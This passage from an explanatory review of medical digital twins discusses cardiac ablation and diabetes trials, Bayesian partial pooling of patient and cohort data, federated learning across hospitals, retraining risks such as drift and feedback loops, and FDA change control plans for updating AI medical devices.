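IHU Liryc describes the recurrence result as "increased effectiveness", but 113 patients are too few to show that. With groups of about equal size, the 10-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +26 points. The American College of Cardiology reports that even the per-protocol difference, 80.4% against 66%, was not statistically significant. A trial would need over 600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. The institute also reports 90% fewer arrhythmia episodes in the CT group, but gives no matching figure for the conventional group. Patients joined the trial after a bad spell of arrhythmia, so their episodes would probably have become less frequent anyway, and conventional ablation reduces them too.

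*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Image-Guided Ablation vs. Conventional Ablation*, a French cost analysis of the trial by Azzouz, found no difference in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long and how well patients live. CT guidance saved the health system an estimated €3,590 per patient over 12 months. The confidence interval ran from an extra cost of €1,789 to a saving of €9,352, and the probability of any saving was 88%.

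IHU Liryc and Azzouz both call the CT model a digital twin. *Imaging‐Aided VT Ablation* (Sacristan, Cochet and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which targets places where the thickness of the heart wall varies, as a stand-in for the circuits a catheter would map. In *VT ablation based on CT imaging substrate visualization*, doctors at the German Heart Center in Munich used published recommendations and their own experience to look for likely circuits on inHEART's models, and lined up each model with a map from the catheter.

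As described, the model does not simulate the heart's electrical activity or predict the effect of a particular burn. It comes from one patient and influences that patient's treatment, but nobody updates it with later data. It is better called a digital model of the anatomy, with rules for reading it. InEurHeart is therefore good evidence that planning from a CT scan saves time, but it provides no evidence about simulated treatment.

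The TWIN-VT models do simulate treatments, so they come much closer to the National Academies' definition. But the team built them for a single procedure, and the published accounts describe no updating afterwards, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude them too.

Heart specialists already use one other simulation routinely. It solves the equations of fluid flow for a patient's coronary arteries, using a CT scan, to estimate whether a narrowing restricts blood flow. *Digital twins for cardiac electrophysiology* counts it among the most established clinical uses of digital twins, with tests in randomised trials and clearance in Europe and the US. Doctors can check the estimate by measuring the pressure in the same artery with a wire, which gave its developers an advantage that designers of treatment simulations lack. For atrial fibrillation, a more common arrhythmia, *Artificial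 Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* mentions a multicentre randomised study of virtual ablation, and the Johns Hopkins group has begun its own trial.

### Diabetes twins, and the care that comes with them

A cancer patient can't try several treatments from the same starting point, which *Predictive Digital Twins with Quantified Uncertainty for Patient-Specific Decision Making in Oncology* gives as a reason for simulating them. Insulin, by contrast, wears off within hours, so a person with type 1 diabetes repeatedly returns to roughly the same state, and a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A twin can predict the effect of a new insulin setting, and the person can try that setting the next day.

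*Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (Kovatchev et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that 72 people with type 1 diabetes completed over six months. All wore a pump whose software adjusted insulin according to a glucose sensor. The researchers built a twin of each person's glucose metabolism and used it every two weeks to tune the pump software. Participants could also replay past days on their twin to see what a different choice would have done. The trial compared the use of twins with ordinary feedback, the graphs and summary figures that many patients already see. Two groups received both, in opposite orders.

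With the twin, the share of time participants' glucose was between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L rose from 72% to 77%, a gain of a little over an hour a day. HbA1c, the blood test for average glucose, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Ordinary feedback added nothing to the effect of the pump. Comparing the twin with ordinary feedback is more informative than comparing it with usual care, because participants are then unlikely to have improved just by looking at their data more.

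The trial can't separate the effects of the tuning and the replays, since participants received them together. It also doesn't show that tuning the pump requires a twin. A simple rule, such as lowering one setting whenever night-time glucose falls too low, might have achieved much of the gain, and a third group using such a rule would test that. The order of the two phases could also have affected the results, because people who had the twin first could have carried its settings or the habits they had learned into the second phase.

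In a randomised trial published in *NEJM Catalyst* in 2025, a Cleveland Clinic team led by Kevin Pantalone compared usual care with a commercial programme from Twin Health in 150 people with type 2 diabetes over a year. The programme combines a twin, trained on sensor data and blood tests, with support from coaches and clinicians and an app that gives personal advice on food, activity and sleep. At the end, 71% of the programme group had an HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with 2% of the usual-care group.

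That difference is huge, and chance can't explain it, but the endpoint favours the programme. A patient with an HbA1c of 6.3% who still takes a second diabetes drug counts as a failure, even though the diabetes is well controlled. The programme's clinicians set out to withdraw such drugs, while ordinary doctors have little reason to stop a drug that is working.

The trial is good evidence that the whole programme helps people control their diabetes with fewer drugs. We don't know how much of the benefit comes from the twin, because the usual-care group also went without the programme's coaching and constant attention to diet, which can lower glucose without any model. A trial could measure the twin's contribution by giving the control group the same sensors, coaches and rules for withdrawing drugs, but standard dietary advice instead of the twin's.

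## How an evolving twin links each patient to a cohort

At a patient's first clinic visit, the twin has a handful of that patient's measurements and the records of perhaps thousands of other people, so its early forecasts depend almost entirely on those records. The patient's own results should count for more as they accumulate. In an evolving twin, the patient's record also changes the forecasts for other people.

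### Three meanings of "update"

Take a patient with a small tumour that doctors are monitoring with repeated scans. "Updating the twin" can mean any of three things.

| What changes | Example | Whose forecasts change |
|---|---|---|
| The data about the patient | A new scan gives the current tumour volume | This patient's |
| The patient's own parameters | The scans show faster growth than expected, so the twin raises this tumour's growth rate | This patient's |
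| The shared models | Retraining on the cohort changes how much a given tumour marker raises the risk | Everyone's, including people with no new data |

The difference between the old and retrained models matters most for people who have had no recent tests. Suppose the old models used a man's last PSA test to estimate his risk of high-grade cancer at 9%, and the retrained models estimate it at 12% from the same test. A urologist who orders a biopsy when the risk is above 10% would now order one, although the man has no new test results.

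In the Heidelberg design, new patient data trigger the recalculation, so his estimated risk would probably change at his next test. The urologist would then see the combined effect of a new PSA value and new models. Separating the two effects requires running the old models on the new data, which is possible only if the hospital has kept the old models.

Nitschke and colleagues describe how new data enter the twin and how the shared models retrain. They leave the patient's own parameters to each base model. A tumour growth model has such parameters, but John Smith's clinical risk calculator has none, because it applies the same formula to every man.

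### When a record enters the digital cohort

Three programs, called updaters, move data around the Heidelberg loop. The first saves each newly calculated state of John Smith to his file. The second copies his record to the digital cohort when he finishes his care or its current phase. The third retrains the base models and the fusion models after a number of new records have arrived.

The time between retrainings depends on the disease and the size of the hospital. Sarah Jane's survival takes months or years to become known, unlike John Smith's biopsy result, and the models that forecast it retrain only every few years instead of about once a year. The models use only the measured data from her record, so they don't train on the twin's own prediction of her MGMT status.

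Patients still in care then get new base models and new fusion weights. A patient like John Smith will rarely benefit from his own record, because the decision about his biopsy comes long before the retraining. But if he is still being monitored a year later, his next estimate will draw on a year of other men's results. Glioblastoma patients gain much less, because most will die before the models are trained on data from anyone diagnosed at the same time, and the retrained models will reflect treatments from several years earlier.

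Waiting for complete outcomes can also distort the cohort. If 100 glioblastoma patients started treatment exactly a year ago, with a median survival of 15 months and a constant death rate, about 43 of them would have died by now. If the cohort included only those 43, it would look as if nobody who started that day had survived 12 months, when 57% had. Statisticians solve this by recording living patients as "alive at last contact", which survival models can use. A hospital that followed the published timetable literally would need to add that step.

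### Weighing one patient against the cohort

The twin can estimate the monitored tumour's growth rate by partial pooling, in which each patient has their own parameters, drawn from a distribution shared by the whole population. This is a compromise between using the cohort's average for everyone, which ignores the individual patient, and relying on the patient's scans alone, which works badly when there are only two. *Daily estimates of clinical severity of symptoms in bipolar disorder* describes the same approach for modelling symptoms from smartphone questionnaires.

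Let $\theta$ be the patient's true growth rate and $\hat\theta$ the estimate from the patient's scans, with standard error $s$. The rates in the cohort have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$:

$$\theta \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \hat\theta \sim N(\theta, s^2)$$

Bayes' rule then gives a weighted average of the patient's estimate and the cohort mean:

$$\theta_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\hat\theta + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

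Suppose the cohort's mean growth rate is 0.10 per month with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the estimate from the patient's scans is 0.20. After two scans, the standard error of that estimate might be 0.06, so the patient's data get a weight of 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0036), or 0.31. After several more scans it might be 0.02, which raises the weight to 0.80. The last column shows the volume a 5 ml tumour would reach after a year of steady exponential growth.

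| What the twin uses | Weight on the patient's data | Growth rate | Volume after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort mean only | 0 | 0.10 | 17 ml |
| Both, standard error 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 24 ml |
| Both, standard error 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 43 ml |
| Patient's scans only | 1 | 0.20 | 55 ml |

The twin lowers the measured growth rate from 0.20 to 0.13 because the cohort contains far more average tumours than very fast ones. An estimate of 0.20 from two scans is therefore more likely to come from a slower tumour with a measurement error than from a tumour that really grows that fast.

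The spread $\tau$ matters as much as the standard error. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the early scans would have a weight of only 0.03 and the estimate would be 0.103. Such a low weight is reasonable if patients really are that similar, but a cohort can also look uniform because a trial excluded unusual patients.

Developers can also give some parameters the same value for every patient and let others vary. *Personalizing Cancer Models under Data Scarcity via Parameter Decomposition* (2026) splits the parameters of tumour growth models in this way and reports more accurate fits when each patient has few measurements. The tests used only synthetic data, generated from the kind of growth equations the method assumes.

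### A patient unlike anyone in the cohort

If the patient has a rare subtype that is missing from the cohort, the formula still gives an early estimate of 0.13 and a forecast of 24 ml after a year. If growth rates in that subtype average 0.25, again with a standard deviation of 0.04, a cohort of patients with it would have given an estimate of 0.23 and a forecast of over 80 ml.

The twin's stated uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem, because its 95% range for the growth rate, about 0.07 to 0.20, excludes the subtype's average. More scans would correct most of the error. If they reduced the standard error to 0.02, the twin would estimate 0.18, compared with 0.21 using the right cohort.

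Developers could make the twin flag patients who don't fit the cohort, but the flag would come late. Early on, when the standard error is 0.06, about one cohort patient in six would have an estimate as far from the mean as this patient's 0.20, so the estimate isn't very surprising. When the standard error has fallen to 0.02, only about one in 40 would, but by then the patient's own data would have corrected most of the twin's error.

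Drug dosing software has the same problem. It starts from a population model, usually built from clinical trial data, and adjusts it to the drug levels in the patient's blood. Thoma, Hartung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation for continual learning during model-informed precision dosing* that trial participants tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. Dose recommendations can therefore be biased until enough blood results arrive.

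One remedy is to trust the cohort less. The pooled estimate is the value of $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{(\hat\theta - \theta)^2}{s^2} + c\,\frac{(\theta - \mu)^2}{\tau^2}$$

with $c = 1$. Lowering $c$ weakens the pull towards the cohort mean. With $c = 0.3$, the early scans get a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.31, and the estimate rises from 0.13 to 0.16.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Performance of Bayesian Methods to Forecast Vancomycin Concentration*, tested this on the records of 110 critically ill children in Hanoi. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, so doctors measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose. The ordinary pooled method forecast the next level about 15% too low on average. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high, because a doctor who expects a low level may raise the dose. A simple calculation from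 two of the child's own blood samples, with no population data, gave forecasts about 10% too low.

The best method's forecasts were about 5% too low on average. It used the team's own dosing software, in which a machine-learning model chose how to weight the child's data against the population model at each dosing decision. Errors were still typically around 40% with every method. Giving the population model less weight removed much of the systematic error but very little of the scatter, perhaps because the children's condition was changing from day to day. Each extra day before the next blood test lowered the forecasts by about another 3 percentage points.

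The assumption that growth rates follow a bell curve can also be wrong. Suppose half of the cohort's tumours grow at 0.06 per month and half at 0.14. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.04, as before, but no tumour grows at 0.10. For a patient whose scans suggest 0.10, partial pooling gives 0.10, even though the true rate is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.14. After a year, a 5 ml tumour would be about 10 ml at the lower rate and 27 ml at the higher.

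*Predicting Radiotherapy Patient Outcomes with Real-Time Clinical Data Using Mathematical Modelling* assumed no particular shape for the distribution across its 51 patients, because they fell into distinct classes of response. It trained the model first on 40 of them. *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (2026) uses a prostate cancer model in which every parameter can vary between patients, and fits it to each man's PSA results and treatment schedule. This avoids forcing the parameters into a simple pattern, but the other patients' data do less to improve the estimates for a man with only a few PSA results.

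### How the cohort itself learns

The cohort's mean and spread stayed fixed in all of these calculations, so the twin was personalised but not evolving. The same is true of Chaudhuri and colleagues' brain tumour twin as Vallée describes it, because each patient's scans adjust only that patient's parameters.

Thoma and colleagues add a level above the patients, in which the cohort's mean and spread are themselves uncertain. Write $\zeta$ for the mean and spread together and $y_i$ for the data from patient $i$. The probability of the data from $N$ patients is

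$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid \zeta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \int p(y_i \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \zeta)\, d\theta$$

Nobody observes a patient's true $\theta$, so the integral averages over all its possible values. Multiplying the result by a prior for $\zeta$ gives an updated estimate of the cohort.

The width of that prior determines how quickly new patients' data change the cohort mean. Suppose the mean growth rate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.008, which is what 25 precisely measured patients would give. If ten new patients have early estimates that average 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.06, the cohort mean rises only to 0.11. If the developers had widened the prior's standard error to 0.03, because they expected clinic patients to differ from trial participants, the mean would have risen to 0.16. With the wider prior, the mean adjusts sooner to a real difference, but ten unusual patients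 or one faulty scanner can also change everyone's forecasts.

The calculation is slow because each evaluation of the integral requires solving the drug model's equations many times. The most accurate method that Thoma and colleagues tested reprocesses all the patients' data. A *particle filter* instead keeps a set of candidate values for $\zeta$ and gives more weight to those that fit each new patient well. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 simulated patients for each, every new patient requires a million simulations. A variant that reuses the same simulated patients for all the candidates needs 1,000. This variant gave the best compromise between accuracy and computing time in tests on a deliberately simple drug model.

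This cohort is updated after every patient, whereas the Heidelberg models are retrained in batches. Batch retraining responds more slowly to changes, but it gives the hospital a fixed point to test the new models before anyone uses them.

Maier, Wiljes and colleagues (2022), in *A continued learning approach for model-informed precision dosing*, had earlier separated the two steps, using the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel as their example. Their method first estimates each patient's parameters, then uses a summary of them to update the population model. Only the summary has to leave the hospital, so several hospitals can improve one model without exchanging patients' blood results.

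### Population calibration

Partial pooling pulls a patient's parameters towards the cohort's, and Vallée proposes a similar constraint on the twin's predictions. In *Digital Twins for Personalized Medicine Require Epidemiological Data and Mathematical Modeling* (2025), Vallée argued that most designs concentrate on computing power, data fusion and sensors, without enough grounding in population data. The 2026 paper turns that grounding into a property developers can check. A twin is *population-calibrated* when its predicted risks and simulated futures match what happened to comparable patients in the setting where doctors will use it, both overall and within clinically relevant groups.

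For trajectories, the requirement in symbols is

$$\hat F_{g,h}(Y) \approx F^{\text{obs}}_{g,h}(Y)$$

where $Y$ is the patient's future state, $g$ the group and $h$ how far ahead the forecast looks. The left side is the distribution of states in the twin's simulations, and the right side is the distribution in real patients.

An evolving twin must get the timing of events right as well as the overall risk. Suppose a twin simulates men under monitoring for prostate cancer and correctly predicts that 20% will have surgery within five years. If 12% of the simulated men have surgery in the first year, compared with 4% of the real ones, a hospital using the simulation to plan that year would reserve three times as many operating slots as it needs.

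Vallée gives a similar example from heart disease. A model can predict five-year risk correctly in a new group of patients and still overestimate the benefit of a treatment if its simulated patients take every dose and never die of other causes.

As with the hourly counts in intensive care, matching a group is weak evidence about an individual. A twin could match the group while ignoring everything about a patient except which group he belongs to, so developers also need to show that forecasts from a patient's own data are more accurate than the group average.

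"Comparable" is also hard to define. If a hospital sorts 2,000 men it has followed by five age bands, three PSA bands, two categories of family history and four clinics, it gets 120 groups of about 17 men each. If the twin predicts a 20% risk for one group, anywhere from one to seven events would be unsurprising, so the twin could hardly fail the test. Broader groups would make the test stronger, but the men in them would be less alike. For a rare disease, even the broadest group may have only 17 patients, so the twin's calibration remains unknown.

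Vallée applies the requirement mainly to twins that learn from patient data, because mechanistic twins often deal with cases that have no comparable patients. Requiring a forecast for an untried radiotherapy schedule to match the outcomes of usual care could penalise the twin for correctly predicting an improvement.

### Linking hospitals

A group of patients missing from one hospital's cohort may be well represented in another's. Nitschke and colleagues hope that linking several clinics' data systems will let twins cover rare cases. The simplest way is to pool all the records in one place, but data-protection law and hospital policies often make this difficult.

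In *federated learning*, hospitals train a shared model without moving their patient records. Usually a central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns the changed parameters. The server averages them, often giving larger hospitals more weight, and sends out the result for another round.

Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, compared several approaches to predicting kidney injury after heart surgery. They trained on 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals, then tested on later patients and on four hospitals that contributed no training data. In their own method, federated stacking, each hospital trains one model and shares it once, and a second model learns how much weight to give each hospital's prediction. This is much like a Heidelberg fusion model with one base model per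 hospital. The table gives AUCs for kidney injury of any severity.

| Approach | Later patients | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's own model | 0.770 | n/a |
| Federated stacking | 0.826 | 0.865 |
| Weighted average of the hospitals' models | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| One model trained on pooled records | 0.856 | 0.882 |

No hospital did best with its own model. Five hospitals had too few cases to train a model for this outcome, but the pooled model reached an AUC above 0.80 at four of them. A network of just four hospitals provided about half of the gain over a single hospital. The weighted average did at least as well as stacking for this outcome, so the extra complexity of stacking wasn't justified, although stacking was slightly better for severe injury at the new hospitals.

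These are large improvements in ranking, but Cao and colleagues checked calibration only across all the hospitals together, so a hospital joining such a network would still have to compare the predicted risks with its own patients' outcomes. The study also used stored research data that the team could pool to train a model, so it didn't test whether hospitals can run the method while keeping their records separate.

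Small hospitals gain most from partial pooling. In the tumour example, suppose that hospitals' average growth rates vary around the network's average with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a hospital with ten patients, whose growth rates are each estimated with a standard error of 0.06, the model would give the hospital's own average a weight of 0.43 and the network's average the remaining 0.57. With 200 such patients, the hospital's own average would get a weight of 0.94.

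Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, found this pattern among 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. The significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Federated training raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a neural network and 0.05 for a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, which has few parameters and so needs less data.

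A hospital can also train the shared model a little further on its own patients, which is roughly equivalent to partial pooling between hospitals. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports that this method predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.758, slightly better than the 0.747 for models that each site trained alone. The best model trained on pooled data reached 0.762.

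*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies containing 8,149 comparisons. Methods that kept data at each site were more accurate than purely local training in 83% of comparisons. Pooled training was more accurate than these methods in 78% of comparisons but had a higher AUC in only 51%. Accuracy depends on the decision threshold and AUC doesn't, so some of pooling's advantage may be a calibration difference that each hospital could correct. Many comparisons came from the same papers, so the percentages are less certain than 8,149 independent comparisons would make them.

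Esmaeili, Woodman and colleagues share a model in a different way.

*Cohort-amortized personalization* (2026) describes brain twins that locate where a patient's epileptic seizures start. A statistical description of how brain connections and seizure sources vary across a cohort is used to simulate thousands of virtual patients. A network trained on these simulations then estimates a real patient's parameters from brain recordings. Another hospital needs only the trained network, which can fit a new patient in seconds.

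In 21 patients, the network's F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.46 for fitting each patient separately, which took two to four hours per patient. The F1 score combines the share of predicted regions that were right with the share of right regions that the method found, and 1 is perfect. The confidence intervals overlap, so the network seems about as accurate as separate fitting, and it is much faster. These results still need to be confirmed in new patients, because the statistical description drew on doctors' assessments of the same 21 people. Esmaeili and colleagues found that leaving out any one patient barely changed the description, but this is a weaker check than testing the method on patients whose data it has never used.

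Running such schemes between working hospitals is harder than simulating them, and *Real-world federated learning in radiology* notes that most federated research is still done in simulation. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* describes RACOON, a network that connects all 38 of Germany's university radiology departments and the German Cancer Research Center. Each site has a node with tools for labelling images and training models locally, and a secure cloud can hold pooled datasets. For John Smith's twin, the network could help train the model that scores his MRI. His risk models would also need PSA values, family histories and biopsy grades, which the hospitals would first have to record in the same way.

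## How retraining an evolving twin can fail, and how changes are controlled

After each retraining, a hospital's existing test results apply to a version of the model it no longer runs. Those results may still be a good guide to the new version, because most of the training records are the same, but nobody can be sure until someone tests it.

Improving one model can make the twin as a whole less accurate. Suppose the radiomics model underestimated risk, and the hospital compensated by fitting a recalibration curve that raised the combined result. If retraining corrects the radiomics model and nobody refits the curve, the twin will overestimate patients' risk.

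Nitschke and colleagues see retraining mainly as a way to save work and money. Updating a decision tool usually means repeating laborious, expensive clinical studies. They argue that a twin can instead adapt through regular retraining, which a hospital could fully automate once it has ensured the quality of the data.

No hospital can afford to run a trial for every yearly retraining, and a twin that never changes may slowly go out of date. But good data is not enough to justify automating retraining, which can go wrong even when every record in the cohort is correct.

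### Drift

Drift is a change over time in patients, measurements or practice that makes a model less accurate. Retraining is the usual fix, and it works well for gradual changes in patients, such as a rising average age.

Retraining is a poor fix when the laboratory changes its test. Suppose a new PSA test reads 20% higher on the same blood, and the twin's model treats the odds of cancer as proportional to PSA. The model now puts a man whose risk is 9% at 10.6%, so a urologist who biopsies anyone above 10% orders a biopsy. Retraining on a cohort with half its results from each test corrects only part of the error, because the model can't tell which test produced which result. Dividing the new readings by 1.2 would correct all of it from the day the laboratory switches.

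A change in coding can do similar damage. Suppose a new records system stores a blank family history as "none". Before the switch, a blank stopped the clinical calculator from running, and the fusion model relied on the other two models. Now the calculator runs on a value that may be wrong. Retraining makes this worse, because the "none" group now includes men whose relatives had prostate cancer, so the retrained model gives family history too little weight.

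If a clinic adopts a biopsy method that finds more of the cancers present, its earlier records understate the risk, and the hospital should give them less weight or drop them when it retrains the twin. Automatic yearly retraining would apply the same remedy whatever had gone wrong, so someone has to find the cause first.

Models don't always get worse with time, as the liver transplant model showed, but a slow decline is easy to miss. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual losses of accuracy because companies don't have to report them.

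### Lost abilities and hidden declines

Developers must decide how many old records to keep in the training data. Suppose the cohort covers five years with equal numbers of patients, and the risk in one group of men jumped from 10% to 20% in the last year. A model trained on all five years would estimate their risk at about 12%. A model trained on the last year alone would estimate it at about 20%, but would have only a fifth of the data to learn from.

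Training on recent records alone can also make a model lose what it had learned about patients who are missing from those records, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If another clinic looked after the men over 75 for a year, a twin retrained on that year's records might perform worse for them when they came back than it did before they left.

The twin's average accuracy can hide such a loss. In this invented test, both versions assess the same men.

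| Age group | Men with cancer | Old version finds | New version finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 90 | 70 | 76 |
| 75 and over | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Everyone | 100 | 78 | 80 |

The new version finds more cancers than the old one overall but only half as many in the older men, so a team that looks only at the overall figures in the bottom row would release it.

A team has only ten cancers to judge by among the older men. If four men lost their correct result and none gained one, luck alone would produce such a one-sided change about one time in eight. That wouldn't be statistically significant, but releasing the new version for older men on that basis would be unwise. The team could keep the old version for them while it collects more cases.

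### Learning from the twin's own decisions

An evolving twin influences which patients get a test, then learns from the results. Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy when the twin estimates a man's risk to be above 15%. Of 1,000 men, 400 are above the threshold, and biopsies find high-grade cancer in 160 of them. The other 600 are not biopsied, so the 60 among them who also have high-grade cancer go undiagnosed.

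| How the hospital handles the 600 | Men in the data | Cancers in the data | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Counts them as healthy | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
| Truth | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |

The true prevalence is

$$0.4 \times 0.40 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.22$$

and the hospital knows every number in this sum except the 0.10. All of its records are accurate, so a check of data quality wouldn't reveal the problem.

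If the hospital counts the 600 as healthy, it multiplies each of the twin's risks by 160/220, or 0.73. A man at 18% drops to 13% and no longer gets a biopsy. If he has cancer, it goes undetected, and the next retraining lowers the risks again. If the hospital instead leaves the 600 out, it scales the risks up to match a prevalence of 40%, multiplying them by 1.8. A man at 10% then rises to 18% and has a biopsy he probably didn't need. This error tends to shrink over time, because biopsies on lower-risk men bring the apparent prevalence back down. Counting untested men as healthy is more dangerous, because each round of retraining leads to fewer of the biopsies that would reveal the mistake.

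A model that predicts risk from each man's own data can do better than this crude scaling. If the urologists always follow the twin, the 400 men are a fair sample of men with results like theirs, and the model can learn their risks correctly. Its predictions for men below the threshold are still guesses. In practice, urologists also biopsy some low-risk men because of other concerns, and cancer is probably more common among those men than among others with the same predicted risk.

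The provenance chain stops feedback loops inside the graph but not this one, which runs through the urologist's decision, the biopsy and the next year's training. The biopsy result also starts a new chain, which does not record that the twin's estimate led to the biopsy. Developers could keep that information separately by storing, with each record, the risk the urologist saw, the version of the twin that produced it and the urologist's decision.

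The hospital could estimate the missing number by offering biopsies to a random sample of the 600. Among 60 men it would expect to find about six cancers, each representing ten men in the full group. But it could easily find as few as two or as many as 11, so its estimate of overall prevalence could fall anywhere from 18% to 27%. An invasive test on low-risk men is also hard to justify just to get better data, unless they have agreed to join a study. Following the 600 with PSA tests and cancer registries is less invasive but takes years.

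### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A twin can also change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will be alive in six months and treats only those with the best outlook. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

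With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results might look like this.

| Policy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUC goes up because the gap between the groups has widened. Anyone monitoring the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

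Calibration does change in this example, since the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients lived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either the hospital's treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, but so do harmful models and models affected by drift.

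Retraining removes even this ambiguous warning. The retrained model would predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy. It would be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75, and doctors would have even more reason to think that these patients cannot be helped. The proof covers a single model put into use once, without updates, so applying it to evolving twins is an extension, though a fairly direct one.

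A twin can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it identifies patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack, doctors treat them, and their risk falls to 15%, below the 20% risk of untreated patients. The twin's AUC collapses because the treatment it prompted worked. If it retrains without accounting for the treatment, it learns that these patients are at lower risk than the others, and their doctors may stop treating them.

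The mathematics assumes a very simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real treatment policies are more complicated, but in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC rose after release, in some cases by more than 0.1.

One recommended way to test a model is a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors, chosen at random, get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing outcomes before and after release is less reliable, because other things change in the meantime. A two-year trial of an evolving twin could span two retrainings, so the researchers would have to decide whether to test one fixed version or the whole procedure of retraining and release.

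### Change control plans in the United States

A company generally has to send the FDA another submission to change a device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for AI software, the predetermined change control plan, which a 2022 law authorised. The company describes its planned changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

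The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. The agency reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. The right-hand column shows how a company might fill in each part for John Smith's twin.

| Part | Contents | For the prostate twin |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it happens, whether software makes it automatically and whether every hospital gets the same one | Yearly retraining of the three risk models and the fusion weights, using the same inputs |
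| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test against fixed pass marks, release the update and monitor it | Tests on men whose records played no part in training |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others | Whether retraining one model upsets the combined risk |

A plan can include retraining the device to improve accuracy, supporting new equipment such as another make of scanner, adding limited new inputs such as age, and improving performance for a subgroup the device already covers. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the company can test individually. The device has to keep its intended use.

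The agency's invented examples show how strict this is. A company may retrain an intensive care alarm to give fewer false alarms if its plan includes that change. If the retrained alarm can also predict a patient's collapse, the company needs a new submission before it can advertise that ability. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method for establishing the correct answers. It also needs a new submission, because it didn't follow its own protocol.

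Yearly retraining of a prostate twin could therefore fit into a plan. Nitschke and colleagues also hope continuous learning will help a twin handle patients from other countries and institutions, but extending it to a population outside the device's intended use would need a new submission. If each hospital retrained the twin on its own patients, the plan would also have to specify which local conditions justify a local version.

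The FDA will consider automatic updates, but it suggests that companies limit what the software may change by itself and talk to the agency early. If a new version fails its acceptance criteria and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the FDA recommends that the company record the failure and keep that version out of use. Most of the guidance consists of recommendations, but a company that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action.

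These rules don't require a clinical trial for every retraining, so the Heidelberg group's hope of avoiding repeated studies is partly realistic. But the FDA wants every version tested against criteria fixed in advance, which goes well beyond ensuring data quality. Nitschke and colleagues accept some of this themselves, calling for a robust control system for each model and systematic reports to regulators. They also expect compliance to restrict parts of their design.

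Monitoring under the plans centres on predictive performance, a weakness that van Amsterdam and colleagues identified in the FDA's earlier guiding principles. The 2024 guidance also covers adverse events. But if a patient dies of cancer after a doctor withheld radiotherapy on the model's advice, probably no one would report the death as a fault in the software.

Most makers of AI devices do not yet use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and *AEGIS* describes the models in them as generally locked after authorisation.

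### An update made under an authorised plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is a rare public example. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that adds a new network and also uses age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If a patient lacks those measurements, the software uses the first version.

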